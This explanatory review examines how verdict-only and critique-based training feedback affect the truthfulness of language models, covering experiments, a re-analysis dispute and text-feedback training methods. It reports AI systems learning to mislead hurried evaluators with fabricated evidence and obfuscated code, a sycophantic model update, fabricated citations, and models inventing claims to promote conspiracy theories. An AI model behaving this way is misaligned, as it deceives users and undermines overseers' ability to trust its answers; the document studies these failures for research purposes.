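# How the quality of explanations in training feedback affects the truthfulness of AI systems

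## What are verdicts and reasoned feedback, and how could either teach a model to state falsehoods?

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting which words come next. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, then train it further to answer questions, follow instructions and, ideally, avoid saying false things. Much of this later training uses feedback, in which a person or another model assesses the model's answers. Often the feedback is only a verdict that an answer is right or wrong, or that one answer is better than another. Reasoned feedback also includes a written explanation. This may be a critique, which describes what is wrong with an answer and perhaps how to fix it, or a rationale, which gives the reason for a judgment such as a preference between two answers.

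A verdict carries very little information and can be wrong. If a judge tends to accept a certain kind of false answer, training on its verdicts will make that kind of answer more common. Adding reasons might help the judge catch the error or teach the model what the error was. But reasons can also be false, or true but useless, and some persuade a judge despite being neither correct nor relevant.

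### How feedback changes a model

Reinforcement learning trains a system by reward, and in its classical form someone specifies the reward in advance. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this works for a game because winning is easy to define. Nobody has a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question, but people can pick the better of two answers, so developers collect those choices instead.

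OpenAI's *learning to summarize with human feedback* describes an early case. Contractors read a Reddit post and two summaries of it, and chose the summary they preferred. OpenAI used these choices to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers in people's place. The summarising model then wrote summaries, and the reward model scored them. Training shifted the summarising model towards summaries that scored well, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. The model in training is called the policy, and the judge is the person or model whose verdict sets the reward.

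*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) describes a common form of the updating step. The policy writes several answers to the same question, and each gets a reward. The algorithm compares each reward with the group's average, then makes the above-average answers more likely and the below-average ones less likely. Rad and colleagues liken this to natural selection, and the comparison is apt in one important respect: the step acts on scores, regardless of why an answer scored well. It also can't reinforce an answer that the policy never produces.

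Human preferences are now only one source of reward. In many mathematics and programming tasks, a program checks the answer against a key or runs tests on it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) includes both this method and preference training in the standard recipe. Where no such check exists, a language model can judge the answer, which is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

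To measure how often a judge errs, researchers need the correct answers, called the ground truth, but must keep them from the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) did this with mathematics problems. A smaller model, which stayed fixed throughout, judged the policy's solutions, and the researchers used the answer key only for measurement. Such an experiment measures accuracy on checkable problems, which is only partial evidence of general truthfulness, because a model could be accurate at algebra and unreliable about medicine.

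Reward hacking is gaining reward by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task well. OpenAI's labelers liked longer summaries, and the policies drifted to the maximum length allowed. When OpenAI optimised harder against the reward model, the labelers eventually judged the summaries to be worse. A policy can do this without scheming. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that keeping high-scoring outputs is enough to concentrate training on a judge's mistakes, whether or not anything in the system represents those mistakes.

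The kind of error a judge makes may matter more than how often it errs. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic checkers and model judges, found that random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that the policy can learn to trigger can stall training or make performance collapse. A judge that favors confident, well-presented wrong answers makes errors of the second kind.

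### False answers, convincing falsehoods and lies

A false answer does not match the facts. A convincing falsehood is a false answer that the judge accepts as true, so whether an answer counts as one depends on who is judging. A wrong date for a battle may convince a layperson but not a historian.

For a statement to be a lie, the model must also have evidence against it. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *The MASK Benchmark*. They first gave a model a task with some incentive to misstate a fact, such as writing a press statement. They then asked it about the same fact several times in neutral terms and took a consistent reply as its belief. If the earlier statement contradicted that belief, they counted it as a lie. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to hold more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but score lower on honesty (−0.60),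 which a test of factual accuracy would have missed. The models came from different companies with different training methods, so computing power may not be the cause.

Papers define AI lying and honesty in different ways. *Truthful AI* (2021) defines an AI lie without referring to belief, as a false statement strongly selected for the speaker's benefit with little or no pressure towards truth. This definition suits feedback training well, because a process that keeps whatever a judge accepts can select falsehoods without anyone intending it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) instead defines honesty as outputting correct answers.

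Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026) distinguish honesty from truth in *Honesty and Its Limits*, because people can be honestly mistaken or say something true dishonestly. They borrow an example in which John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend this week. She truthfully replies that he has been ill for two weeks, but leaves out that they had a date the night before. A judge that checks each sentence for truth would accept her answer.

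### Where an explanation can enter training

An explanation can appear in three places. It can be in what the judge reads, such as a worked solution in the answer or a critic's objection attached to it. It can be in the judge's own reasoning, if the judge writes out its reasons before deciding. Or it can be in the text the policy learns from, such as a critique of an earlier draft or a document arguing for some claim.

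When the policy writes the explanation for the judge, a high score reinforces the explanation along with the answer. This rewards explanations that persuade the judge. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the policy first reasoned in private, and the judge saw only the solution written for display. Wahi describes a production system in which an automatic process rewrote a model's instructions to raise its score. One rewrite raised the share of outputs whose stated reasons passed a check from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new instructions copied the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the model's precision at finding defects did not change.

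A critic's objection, or the judge's own reasoning, affects the policy only through the score. A careful refutation that leads to a score of zero has the same effect as an arbitrary zero, so these explanations are useful only so far as they make the score more accurate. Reward models usually involve no written reasons, and they inherit the blind spots of the people who trained them. *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, warns that a reward model trained on flawed human judgments can learn to approve subtly incorrect answers and, in the worst case, train a policy to deceive the people supervising it.

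Written feedback has a more direct effect when the policy learns from the text itself. Unlike a verdict, a critique can identify the line where a proof fails. OpenAI said it hoped to try feedback that explains why one output is better than another. But if a critique is mistaken, the policy is trained on the mistake.

### What makes an explanation good

Suppose a model is asked whether 91 is prime. It says yes, and explains that 91 is odd, its digits sum to 10 and it does not end in 5, so it is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5. Each of these reasons is correct and specific enough for anyone to check. The argument is plausible, and if a hurried judge accepts it, it is also persuasive. But it is incomplete, because the model never checks 7, and 7 × 13 = 91.

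Another model answers that 91 is not prime, because numbers ending in 1 are never prime. The answer is right but the reason is false, since 11 is prime. A model might also write "no, 7 × 13 = 91", which is correct, specific and complete. But if it got the answer from training text about 91 often being mistaken for a prime, and added the multiplication afterwards, the explanation is unfaithful because it doesn't describe what produced the answer.

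Researchers often treat some of these qualities as one. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) uses "plausibility" for how convincing an explanation is to people, and *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats plausibility and persuasiveness as a single property. Separating them is useful for training. Plausibility is how believable a reason seems, given what the reader already knows. Persuasiveness is how much the reason changes the judge's verdict, which an experimenter can measure by comparing verdicts with and without it. A long, confident objection may sway a judge that could not follow it. Faithfulness is the hardest to measure because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers rely on indirect tests whose conclusions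 can vary by task and model.

Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, drew up a longer list of twelve attributes from earlier research:

| Attribute | What it asks of a rationale |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Does the model's actual computation, or the evidence provided, support it? |
| Hallucination | Does it bring in information absent from the source? |
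| Repetition | Does it repeat itself needlessly? |
| Informativeness | Does it add relevant detail? |
| Plausibility | Does it sound right, true or not? |
| Self-consistency | Do its steps agree with one another? |
| Source consistency | Does it agree with the problem as stated? |
| Grammar | Is the writing clear and free of mistakes? |
| Arithmetic accuracy | Are the calculations right? |
| Conciseness | Is it as short as it can be without losing information? |
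| Completeness | Does it cover every necessary step? |
| Correctness | Are all its steps and answers objectively correct? |

Li and colleagues then asked which attributes best predict the answer people prefer, using 1,367 mathematical and logical questions from one public collection of human preferences and 80 questions from another. Correctness, plausibility and completeness were among the strongest predictors. The role of correctness is encouraging, but plausibility is by definition independent of truth, so training on such preferences rewards a policy for sounding right as well as for being right. Language models and the paper's three lead authors supplied the attribute scores, so "correctness" here means correctness as those raters judged it, and a plausible rationale could have fooled them too.

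### How the incentive works

The numbers in this example are invented. A policy is given a question it cannot solve. It can output a convincing wrong answer, which the judge accepts 70% of the time, or "I don't know", which the judge accepts 20% of the time. An accepted answer earns one point.

Suppose the policy writes ten answers, five wrong and five saying "I don't know". The average reward is 0.45, with the wrong answers 0.25 above it and the admissions of ignorance 0.25 below. Training therefore makes the wrong answers more common. Once they are nine in ten, the average is 0.65, and "I don't know" falls even further below it. Training can't reinforce the correct answer because the policy never produces it.

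*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, makes a related argument. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a mistake or "I don't know", guessing is always the best strategy, however slim the chance of being right. They propose announcing a confidence threshold *t* and subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each mistake. At *t* = 0.9, a mistake loses nine points, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds 90%.

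This works when the grader can recognise mistakes, but the judge in the example misses most of them. With a threshold of 0.5 and a penalty of one point, the convincing wrong answer still earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average, against zero for "I don't know". A nine-point penalty would make the wrong answer score below zero. But if the judge also rejects one correct answer in ten, a correct answer would earn 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 on average, the same as "I don't know", so training would not favour giving it.

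If a critic shows the judge exactly where the wrong answer fails, acceptance drops from 70% to 15%. That is below the 20% for "I don't know", so the incentive now favors admitting ignorance. But if the critic finds the flaw in only a fraction *q* of cases, average acceptance is 0.70 − 0.55*q*, which falls below 0.20 only when *q* is above about 0.91. If the judge accepted "I don't know" 40% of the time, the critic would need to succeed in only about 55% of cases. The incentive therefore depends on both the critic's reliability and how the judge treats admissions of ignorance.

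Suppose a critic is persuasive, but its objections are unrelated to the truth and it objects to every answer with equal confidence. Suppose it cuts the acceptance rate of correct answers, on questions the policy can solve, from 90% to 50%. Since it doesn't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, suppose the acceptance rate of wrong answers falls in the same proportion, from 70% to about 39%.

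| How often the judge accepts | No critic | Specific, correct objection | Persuasive, empty critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A convincing wrong answer | 70% | 15% | 39% |
| "I don't know" | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| A correct answer | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Gap between correct and wrong | 20 points | 75 points | 11 points |

The bluff still earns more than "I don't know", and the reward for being right has shrunk. In the mathematical model of Rad and colleagues, the gap in the bottom row determines the direction of learning on questions that the policy sometimes gets right. If the gap is positive, correct answers become more common, though generally more slowly when the gap is smaller. By that standard, the empty critic is worse than no critic. The gap can also change during training. If the policy finds a style of wrong answer that the judge accepts 95% of the time, that style will outcompete correct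 answers accepted 90% of the time.

Whether a real critic resembles the useful one or the empty one depends partly on its ability. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that, on programming and logic problems, a critic improved the rewards only when it could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could alone. Rewarding a critic for winning may also make it more like the empty one. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues with no limit on length, the critic's objections grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured wordy arguments. The researchers then capped critiques at 150 words or fewer, which they acknowledge also leaves a critic less room to explain a real mistake.

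## Does training on verdicts alone make models more convincing when they are wrong?

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested with human participants whether training on fallible verdicts makes a model's wrong answers more convincing. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) hardly changed the models' accuracy, but people accepted their wrong answers much more often. A later re-analysis found serious problems with one of the two tasks, so the evidence for the effect is weaker than the original paper suggests, though several other studies of trained models also support it.

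### The experiment

In the reading comprehension task, the model received a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), a question and two possible answers. It had to choose an answer and argue for it. The correct answer came from three to five people who had no time limit. In the other task, the model wrote a Python program to solve a problem, and the program counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's tests, 34 on average. Both tasks measure accuracy on checkable questions, but people also judged the wrong answers, which gives a direct count of how many were convincing.

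Wen and colleagues distinguish between whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time judges it correct, and the automatic score that replaces that person's judgment during training. For the reading task, they tried two reward models to produce this score. One was specific to the task and trained on people's evaluations of answers and arguments about reading passages. The other was a general model trained on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare replies from two models.

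The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they wrote a rule instead. In a pilot study, people checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests. The rule therefore rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. The rule's verdicts correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between two people's verdicts. True correctness correlated with human verdicts at only 0.49.

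The trained models were small, Llama-2-7B for reading and DeepSeek-Coder-7B for programming. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to judge each reading answer. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program. The evaluators could consult the passage or run the code, and they earned more for correct verdicts. They didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after training. At an ordinary reading speed, a person can read about a fifth of a 5,000-token passage in three minutes, so the reading evaluators had to rely heavily on the model's argument.

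| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators accepted | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that discusses the result, reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points under the general reward while approval rose by 9.4 points. The bottom row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the increase. After training with the task-specific reward, the evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, more often than if they had guessed by tossing a coin.

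Error rates rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of the evaluators in the three set-ups, so the result did not come from a few gullible people. The evaluators also did not try less hard with the trained models. They used the full three minutes for reading answers in both cases, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540).

### How the wrong answers changed

The reading model invented evidence both before and after training. Before training, this evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and the model could begin an argument defending one answer and end it defending the other. After training, the evidence fitted the answer and the argument was consistent. In one case, the trained model used made-up economic statistics to support a wrong answer about open-access journals, and the evaluator cited them as a reason for agreeing.

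The programs changed in a similar way. One program from the trained model passed 26.8% of the official tests, while the untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%. Yet the worse program passed every test the evaluators wrote, and its nested loops made the error hard to find. The better program was clearly structured, so the evaluators easily found its mistake.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. A similar probe had been almost perfect at spotting flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but Wen and colleagues' probe did little better than guessing. One possible reason is that their model had no internal sign of error for the probe to find.

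In another experiment, more relevant to the value of reasons, they trained the same kinds of model on true correctness instead of the imperfect scores, then had people judge the answers to 160 of the questions. The models answered correctly more often, and people's acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than it had under the imperfect scores. In the reading task, the reward depended only on the answer, so the explanations were generally unconvincing, and many evaluators chose "unsure".

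These models also learned from verdicts alone, so the main problem seems to have been that the verdicts were wrong too often. Wen and colleagues did not test whether reasoned feedback would have helped, and they name more detailed human feedback as a question for later work.

### The re-analysis

The paper appeared in 2025 at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. At the 2026 conference, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that much of the effect might come from faults in the training set-up. Intending to build on the work, they first ran the original code on the reading task with the general reward model. As in the original study, reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, but about 98% of the trained model's answers were the same letter, A in some runs and B in others. Before this training, the model already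 answered B 88.5% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues traced this to a length limit in the code, which cut each passage to 482 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. They gave GPT-4o, another language model, the full and shortened passages and asked whether the shortened one was enough to settle the question. In about 86–88% of cases it was not. The policy could then only guess between two answers, which is consistent with its accuracy of about 52% before training and 50% after.

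The reward model had even less information. It received the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, but none of the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the text.

Chandna and colleagues then corrected the set-up. They gave both models the full passage, switching from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3.1 because Llama 2 could not take such long inputs. They also had the policy reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and reward rose with it. Given enough information, the policy earned more reward by becoming more accurate, which reverses the original finding.

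The team also ran the new model and instructions with the text cut as before. Accuracy stayed near chance, as expected, but the original pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell did not return. This fits poorly with their claim that the missing text was entirely responsible for that pattern. The older model or the older instructions must have contributed too, and the team did not have the computing budget to separate their effects.

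This version also doesn't show whether the policy became more convincing. Chandna and colleagues counted a run as reward hacking only if accuracy fell, whereas Wen and colleagues were also concerned about approval rising while accuracy stayed the same. A policy whose accuracy stayed near chance could still have learned to argue better, but detecting that would have required human evaluators.

Wen and colleagues replied that the limits were part of the design. They argued that people with little time cannot check a long text, and that a reward model without the passage imitates this. They had not instructed the models to deceive anyone or trained them on deceptive examples. They added that cutting inputs short is common in training software, and that many companies may lack the computing power to avoid it. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never mentions these limits and presents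 its training as standard practice. They also point out that judges in the earlier work that inspired the design had other help, such as a tool for verifying quotations.

The reply is more convincing about the judge than about the policy. A hurried person with a long passage is somewhat like a reward model that never sees the passage. But a developer would normally want the policy to have the passage, and taking it away removes the honest way to earn reward. The reading result is best understood as applying to questions that neither the policy nor the judge can answer, where training favours whatever sounds right. Such questions do occur in practice, but they are not typical of training.

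Chandna and colleagues re-analyzed only part of the original study. They did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain with the task-specific reward model, though that model also lacked the passage. For the programming task, they inspected the code and data but did not retrain the policy. They found that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might encourage dense, hard-to-read programs. Still, they said they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect.

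The programming result is therefore the stronger part of the original evidence, but it depends on only ten evaluators and on a reward for passing only two easy tests. That reward resembled the evaluators' habits, but few developers with a full set of tests would choose it.

### Evidence from other trained models

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. They say commercial systems that learned from users' reactions have already become misleading, and they distinguish this kind of training from training on the judgments of paid annotators. Lambert describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model extremely sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. When one user reported feeling like both a god and a prophet, the model affirmed it. This user already wanted to believe the claim, so the model could win approval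 without arguing well.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compares a model's answers before and after RLHF. After training, more than 80% of answers got the highest satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. Four kinds of misleading language also became more frequent on a test called Marketplace: empty rhetoric, vague "weasel words", unverified claims, and paltering (using true statements to give a false impression). Measuring misleading language comes closer to measuring truthfulness than a programming test does, though some of this language is evasive rather than false.

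Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions on law, science and medicine to twelve versions of openly available models, taken from different stages of training. The rate of fabricated citations was 4.8% in models that had only learned to predict text and 56.7% in those with further training. Naboulsi also built a simple preference model that scored answers on the surface features of their citations, without checking whether the cited works existed. It scored the further-trained models' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations.

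A judge like that would reward fabrication, but Naboulsi did not show that such a reward caused the fabrication. The further-trained models may simply have been following the instruction to supply sources. Before collecting the data, Naboulsi also predicted that fabrication would rise most on the questions where it was most tempting, but it did not. Testing the cause would require changing the reward during training.

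*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes training a policy to change a listener's belief, with a reward that depended only on how far the belief moved. With a stubborn listener, the policy made about one fabricated claim per game at the start and more than six after 100 training steps. This is strong evidence that such a reward can produce falsehoods, because the researchers measured the same policy throughout its training. But they rewarded persuasion directly, whereas a developer who collects ordinary verdicts is trying to reward good answers.

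Deliberately selecting persuasive replies also makes a system more convincing without increasing the model's knowledge. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), researchers generated at least 12 candidate replies at each turn of a conversation and used a reward model to pick the one it predicted would persuade most. This made the systems more persuasive. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) found that models trained on an AI judge's verdicts pick up some of the judge's errors.

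### Why explanations can move a human verdict

Training on verdicts rewards convincing explanations only if explanations change what judges accept. Two large experiments measured this effect in people. Neither trained a model on the participants' verdicts, so they are evidence about the judges but not about what a model would learn.

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) compared false explanations with false verdicts that had no explanation. It analyzed 11,780 ratings of news headlines from 589 participants. Participants rated each headline from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), received feedback from an AI system, and could then revise their rating. Some got only a label such as "This is false". Others also got a reason, which GPT-3 generated by completing the sentence "This is false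 because" or "This is true because". In both groups the feedback was sometimes honest and sometimes deceptive.

A wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. The label therefore accounted for most of the change in belief, and the explanation increased its effect by a little over 40%.

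Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed ratings more than honest ones, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. They had not planned this comparison, and the difference may be partly an artefact, because honest explanations had less room to move people's ratings if their first ratings already leaned towards the truth.

The quality of the reasoning made some difference. Danry and colleagues called an explanation logically valid if the label would have to be true whenever the explanation was true. For false headlines, belief ratings were 0.35 points lower after invalid deceptive explanations than after valid ones. For true headlines, the difference was not statistically significant. Some participants may have noticed when a reason did not support the conclusion, but noticing this would not protect them from a valid argument with a false premise.

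Scores on a test of reflective thinking did not predict resistance to deceptive feedback. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after a deceptive explanation. GPT-3 is now an old model, and the researchers selected its better explanations, so these effects may differ in size with current systems.

*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) helps explain why errors in an argument get through. Participants read a model's reasoning about moral questions, and the researchers had inserted errors into some of it. Participants' trust in the reasoning depended more on whether they agreed with the verdict than on whether they detected an error. They were worse at noticing omissions than contradictions or invented details. A judge like this would accept an argument that leaves out the decisive fact.

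A model has more opportunity to persuade in a conversation than in a single explanation. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then discussed it with a model that the researchers had instructed to argue for or against it. A fact-checking system rated about 91% of the theories as false. Participants rated their belief in the theory from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

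The first three experiments used three versions of GPT-4o: one with almost no safeguards, the standard version, and the standard version with an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

| Version of GPT-4o | Belief change when arguing for the theory | Belief change when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points | 26.5% |
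| Standard | +11.9 points | −12.9 points | 22.8% |
| Told to use only accurate information | +4.6 points | −11.0 points | 5.9% |

In the first two experiments, the truth had no significant advantage in average belief change, but it did in the largest changes. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. Participants in both experiments also rated the misleading model's arguments as stronger, so using those ratings as a reward would have favoured the misleading answers. However, in the paper's pooled analysis of all four experiments, people rated the model more highly when it argued against the theory. This conflicts with the paper's summary, so the ratings are less reliable evidence than the changes in belief.

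The fourth experiment gave Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5.2 explicit permission to invent evidence. When told to argue for a theory, Claude, Gemini and Grok raised belief in it by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points. Only 3.6% of GPT-5.2's claims in that condition were false, compared with 41% for Claude, 82% for Grok and 89% for Gemini. Developers can evidently build a capable model that resists such instructions, although the experiment does not show which part of GPT-5.2's training was responsible.

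Costello and colleagues also tried correcting the misled participants through a second conversation that rebutted the model's specific false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. The researchers also told people that the model had misled them, so the rebuttals may not explain the whole drop. During training, a judge would need the correction before giving a verdict, and would not know in advance which side was wrong.

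Instructing the model to be accurate cut the misleading effect by roughly two-thirds without significantly weakening the arguments against conspiracies. It worked in two ways. In 14.8% of conversations, the model did not argue for the theory as instructed, often because it began presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. In the rest, it argued for the theory with fewer false claims and was 64% as effective as the standard model.

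The remaining effect came largely from accurate statements that the model selected or took out of context so that they suggested a false conclusion. Even in the quarter of conversations where the model's claims were most accurate, belief in the theory rose by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points in the first three experiments. Checking every claim would remove many convincing falsehoods, but a judge would also have to ask whether the claims support the conclusion and what the model left out.

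## Does a model learn more from written criticism than from a verdict?

Wen and colleagues left open whether more detailed feedback would have stopped their models from becoming misleading. Several groups have since compared models trained with written critiques to models trained on verdicts alone. The critiques usually helped, raising scores by more than 40 points on puzzles but by only a few points on competition mathematics. Most of these experiments measured accuracy and took their verdicts from an answer key, so they are only indirect evidence about whether critiques prevent convincing falsehoods.

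### What a critique can add

A right-or-wrong verdict carries at most one bit of information, the amount needed to choose between two equally likely possibilities. It carries less when the result is predictable. On a question the model gets wrong 99% of the time, a verdict carries about 0.08 bits on average.

*LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) gives upper limits on the information in feedback of about 3.3 bits for a score from 1 to 10 and about 17,600 bits for a text of 1,024 tokens. The second figure treats every string of tokens as equally likely, including nonsense, so a real critique contains far less information. A long critique that conveys only that the answer is wrong adds no more than a verdict.

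A useful critique locates the error. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model had to choose 1,970 positive whole numbers that add up to 2,007 and make the sum of their cubes as large as possible. The model correctly set one number to 38 and the rest to 1, but then added wrongly and answered 59,110. A verdict of "wrong" would have penalized the correct approach and the addition error equally. The critic confirmed the approach and corrected the sum to 54,872 + 1,969 = 56,841.

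*Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much searching written criticism could save. Suppose a solution has *L* steps, with *S* options for each. A model that gets only a verdict on the final answer may have to search about *S*^*L* combinations. If a critic always identifies the first wrong step, the model can fix one step at a time, in about *S* × *L* tries. If the critic also supplies the correction, about *L* tries are enough. For ten steps with five options each, that is roughly 9.8 million, 50 and 10 tries. Real solutions don't come with a fixed list of options, and real critics sometimes blame the wrong step, so the actual saving will be smaller.

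Learning from written feedback is older than these methods. Song and colleagues describe an approach that Scheurer and colleagues used in 2023, in which a model revises its answer after feedback and, if the revision is better, trains on producing it directly. In *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report that papers on self-correction, verbal feedback and related topics went from a handful in early 2020 to several hundred. They distinguish feedback that improves a single answer from feedback that changes the model itself. A model can get much better at repairing answers with a critic's help and still be no better without that help.

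### Training with a critic that will not be there later

Song and colleagues designed their method, reinforcement learning from text feedback, around this difficulty. A round of training has four steps:

1. The policy reads a question and writes a first attempt.
2. A critic reads the question and the attempt, and writes a critique of under 200 words. The critique ends by stating whether the attempt was correct.
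3. The policy reads the question, its attempt and the critique, and writes a second attempt. Its instructions are to write a fresh solution that does not mention the critique.
4. Both attempts earn a reward. For puzzles and mathematics, this depends on whether the final answer is correct.

The policy was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the critic was a version of Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters, about 30 times as many as the policy.

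After training, a user normally asks a question once, with no critic available. If developers simply reward both attempts, the policy may learn to use critiques without learning to answer well on its own. On Knights and Knaves, a puzzle in which some characters always tell the truth and the others always lie, simple two-attempt training brought second attempts to 63.6% correct but first attempts to only 35.2%. Training on verdicts alone gave 37.3%. On Shortest Path, which requires finding a route through a grid, second attempts reached 83.6% and first attempts 38.4%.

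The quantity to maximise is therefore the reward for first attempts:

*J*(π) = average of *R*(*x*, *y*)

Here *x* is a question, *y* is an answer that the policy π writes after reading only the question, and *R* is the reward. Song and colleagues propose two ways to raise the reward.

In self-distillation, the policy learns to write its second attempt straight away. The update is

average of (*r*₁ − *b*) × ∇ log π(*y*₁ | *x*)

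where *y*₁ is the second attempt and *r*₁ is its reward. The part after the multiplication sign is the change to the model's parameters that would make *y*₁ more likely as an answer to the question alone, with no critique present. The baseline *b* is the level that the reward must beat, like the group average in verdict-only training.

The choice of baseline matters. The standard choice would be the average reward of the second attempts. If all of them are correct, every reward equals the average of 1, and the policy learns nothing from them, even if all its first attempts were wrong. In these experiments, the policy wrote eight second attempts for each question. If 90% of second attempts are correct, the chance that all eight are correct is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. If a better critic raises the success rate to 99%, it is 92%.

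Song and colleagues instead use the average reward of the first attempts as the baseline, *b*. If two of the eight first attempts were correct, *b* is 0.25, so a correct second attempt scores 0.75 and a wrong one scores −0.25. When all eight second attempts are correct, the policy still learns from them unless all eight first attempts were correct too. This baseline clearly outperformed the standard one on Knights and Knaves and on mathematics.

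In self-distillation, the policy writes its second attempts with a critique in front of it, so they are not a fair sample of what it would write without one. The standard remedy is to weight each answer by its probability without the critique divided by its probability with it. But small differences at each word multiply over a long answer. On one set of competition problems, the typical ratio was around e¹⁴², a number with 62 digits. Song and colleagues dropped the weighting and accepted some bias, which worked better in their tests than limiting the weights.

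Their other method, feedback modelling, trains the policy to predict the critic's words from the question and the policy's own attempt. The full objective is the reward for both attempts minus λ times the prediction error, with λ set to 0.2. This lets the policy learn from every failure. If it solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, verdicts alone provide only about one success to learn from, whereas the critic comments on all thousand attempts.

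The reason predicting criticism should produce better answers is less obvious. Song and colleagues show mathematically that predicting criticism can change parts of the model's internal representation that rare rewards hardly affect. Their proof covers an idealised early stage of training and does not establish that accuracy improves, so the evidence for that comes from the experiments.

### How much the critiques helped

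The table gives results for first attempts, with no critic present. The puzzle and mathematics results are percentages of correct answers, and the writing results are scores out of ten from a model acting as judge.

| Test | Before training | Verdicts only | Critiques, simple training | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
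| Binary Matrix | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500, trained on DAPO | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| MATH500, trained on DeepMath | 37.6 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 59.8 | 63.6 |
| LitBench (stories) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

The gains are largest on the puzzles, where the training and test questions come from the same generator and a method that works for one question works for all of them. Binary Matrix, which asks for the distance from each cell of a grid to the nearest zero, is an exception to the problem with simple training, because practice with critiques carried over almost completely to first attempts. On MATH500, a collection of competition problems, the advantage over verdicts is 2 to 8 points.

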